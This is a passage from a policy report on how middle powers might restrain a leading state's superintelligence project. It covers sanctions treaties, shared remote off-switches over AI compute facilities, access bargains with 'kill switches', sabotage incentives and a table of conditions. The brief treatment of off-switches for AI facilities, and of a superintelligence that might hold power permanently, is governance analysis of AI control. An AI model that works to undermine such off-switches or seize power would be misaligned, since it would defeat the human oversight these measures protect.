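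The group has therefore drafted a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Any state that pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed verification system would face penalties that escalate from sanctions to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect only once its members represent at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.

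This entry threshold works like a fund that returns everyone's money unless it reaches its target, so a state that signs early does not have to confront a superpower with only a few partners. But the requirement that members have 20 per cent of the world's population gives some states great bargaining power. India alone has nearly 18 per cent. If India, China and the United States all stayed out, the members would need about a third of the remaining world population.

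Once the agreement is in force, states are tempted to stay out. Suppose twenty middle powers would each lose 100 if anyone built superintelligence, and joint sanctions would lower the chance of that by one percentage point. The sanctions are worth 1 to each state and 20 in total. If they cost 10 in lost trade and retaliation, no state would impose them alone, but if all twenty split the cost equally, each would gain 0.5.

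Eleven members would also find it worthwhile, at a cost of 0.91 each, while the other nine paid nothing. The drafters deal with this by making membership pay. An outsider that joined as the twelfth member would take on a cost of 0.83, so it would join if trade restrictions against non-members cost it more than that. This is a real advantage over secret sabotage, whose benefits nobody can withhold from a free-rider. (It requires the members to be important enough as trading partners for exclusion to hurt.)

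The agreement also has members escalate together, so that a superpower's retaliation is spread over all of them. A commenter on the proposal replied that the United States could instead pressure members one at a time, making it attractive to leave early. The earlier example had the same weakness, since a leader that named a single victim needed only a quarter as much retaliation to break up a group of four. The drafters accepted the point and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but members would have to be willing to impose them.

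Buying members off may be even easier than threatening them. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off and restore access to the best models, so it can reward a state for staying out and withdraw the reward if the state later joins. The drafters think a government would be hard to tempt if it expects its country to lose its independence even under the best outcome of the race. That agrees with the earlier result that a shared danger makes buy-offs very expensive. But the argument applies only to governments that hold this view, and the drafters admit that more superficial motives could be easy to overcome.

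Another objection in the discussion was that a superpower which expects to reach superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to get there. The drafters agree that economic measures might fail in that case, and they fall back on the right of self-defence. Enforcing the agreement would then require a member to use force, which again raises the question of which member goes first.

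### Giving many states an off-switch

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), which builds on MAIM, is meant to make intervention easy. It would place most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few facilities under an international organisation. If a large enough minority of member states agreed, with about 30 per cent suggested as the threshold, they could halt dangerous work there through remote off-switches. As a last resort, a capable state could attack a facility on its own, and the facilities would be built far from cities to limit the harm.

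If the system existed, free-riding would be a minor problem. A member would give up very little by using an off-switch and could share the blame with the others. A state would also find it harder to protect its project by winning over opponents. With twenty members and a 30 per cent rule, six can stop a project, so the state would have to win over fifteen. In the earlier example, where an operation needed all four rivals, the leader had to win over only one.

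Getting there is much harder, because the leader would have to give up its advantage. MSADS proposes that France, Britain and the European Union press for this by forming a coalition, strengthening their nuclear deterrents and warning early that they might intervene against dangerous AI projects. The warnings would be general and leave the exact threshold vague, to avoid singling out one country.

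At this stage the free-rider problem is severe. France and Britain would risk their relationship with the United States, while every other state that fears American dominance would benefit if the warnings worked. The leader could also offer either country privileged access in return for silence. The strategy's author expects France not to start applying such pressure until AI systems do a substantial part of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

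### Bargaining for a share instead

Middle powers could also use their leverage to get something for themselves. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a plan in which they help the United States beat China in return for continued access to frontier AI. They would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, host data centres, and invest in the leading firms. To make the demand credible, they would have to be willing to supply semiconductor equipment and chips to China if the United States refused.

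Bargaining suffers less from free-riding than sabotage does, because a state that negotiates access gets the benefit itself. The Netherlands shows how much leverage a single state can have. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing chips, as Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes.

States with less to offer could bargain as a group. Chatham House suggests that this works best when they face common threats, trust each other and can enforce collective discipline. It also suggests that smaller groups may find bargaining together easier than the European Union does. But a group's leverage often depends on a few members. If the United States gave the Netherlands and Taiwan everything they wanted, the other members would have much less to threaten it with.

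Access deals can weaken a coalition of trailing states even when nobody intends them to. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data centre project, and received access to advanced models. A state in that position has something to lose by joining sanctions against the United States.

The leader might also stop honouring the bargain once it has won. Forethought proposes that allies demand, at a late stage, "kill switches" that would let them disable American data centres if the United States withdrew their access. Allies could then use the threat of sabotage to hold the United States to the deal. Each ally would still prefer that another used the switch, unless the deal gave each one control over its own.

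As a fallback, Forethought proposes that middle powers demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to attack or subjugate them. That would directly reduce the shared danger and so give middle powers less reason to support sabotage. Forethought concedes that a truly binding version might require the United States to hand power permanently to AI, and would be very hard for others to verify. Middle powers would have to push for it early, since they lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead.

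### What rivals have done so far

Much of the rivalry in news reports differs from sabotage of the leader. Theft and distillation, for example, strengthen the competitor that uses them. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both methods narrow the lead, but the leader's model works as well as before, so other trailing competitors get no free benefit and may fall further behind the one that gained.

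American controls on chip exports lower a rival's performance, so they meet the broad definition of sabotage. But they are imposed by the leader on a trailing competitor, whereas this report is about trailing competitors sabotaging the leader. The leader keeps more of the benefit than any other state would, and it needs less help from others.

*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes a campaign aimed at the leader, in which about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm tried to turn Americans against AI. Opposition to data centres was already widespread, according to polls, so the accounts may have made little difference. If they did slow construction, every foreign competitor would have gained, but such a campaign costs so little that a state with as much at stake as China would have little reason to wait for others to act. This attempt at influence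 is weak evidence of whether China would risk a serious operation, and successful covert sabotage might never be reported.

The new coalitions are mostly not directed against the leader. In April 2026, Britain announced that it would work on AI security with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, but its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said nobody should see this as weakening the relationship with the United States. States have also joined the leader's own group, which is closer to bandwagoning than to joint resistance. Brookings counts 24 signatories to the American-led Pax Silica, which the European Union joined in June 2026 after French opposition.

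Commentators see little prospect of a quick change. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. A Chatham House report on AI governance (2026) calls global coordination "close to impossible" under present conditions and advises states to prepare for a crisis that might make it possible. A crisis could help by convincing many governments at once that they share a danger, but it could also convince just one of them that it has no time to wait.

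### Conditions for each outcome

The conditions in the table are inferred from the models, not from observations of how states behave. They can also conflict. For example, a state may be the only serious rival and still face retaliation that outweighs what it would gain from sabotage.

| | Joint action is more likely when | A lone saboteur is more likely when | The leader is more likely to escape sabotage when |
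|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | A few similar rivals can make binding commitments | There is only one serious rival, or a clear runner-up | Many similar rivals each have a small chance |
| Cost of sabotage | It exceeds any one rival's gain but not their joint gain | It is below one rival's gain | It exceeds even the joint gain |
| Fear of the leader | Many states share it, but none can act alone | One capable state has much more to fear than the rest | Rivals mainly want the prize, or fear the runner-up as much |
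| Retaliation | The leader cannot punish a whole group | The saboteur can hide, or has little to lose | The leader can identify and punish any attacker |
| Timing | All rivals see that the leader will soon be out of reach | One rival sees it before the others | Rivals see it too late, or each expects another to act in time |
| What success requires | Several states must take part, and each can see that the others are ready | One state has the means | Everyone must take part, and the leader can win over one of them |
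| Offers from the leader | Rivals do not trust its promises | It satisfies most rivals but not the most frightened one | It shares access that it can withdraw |
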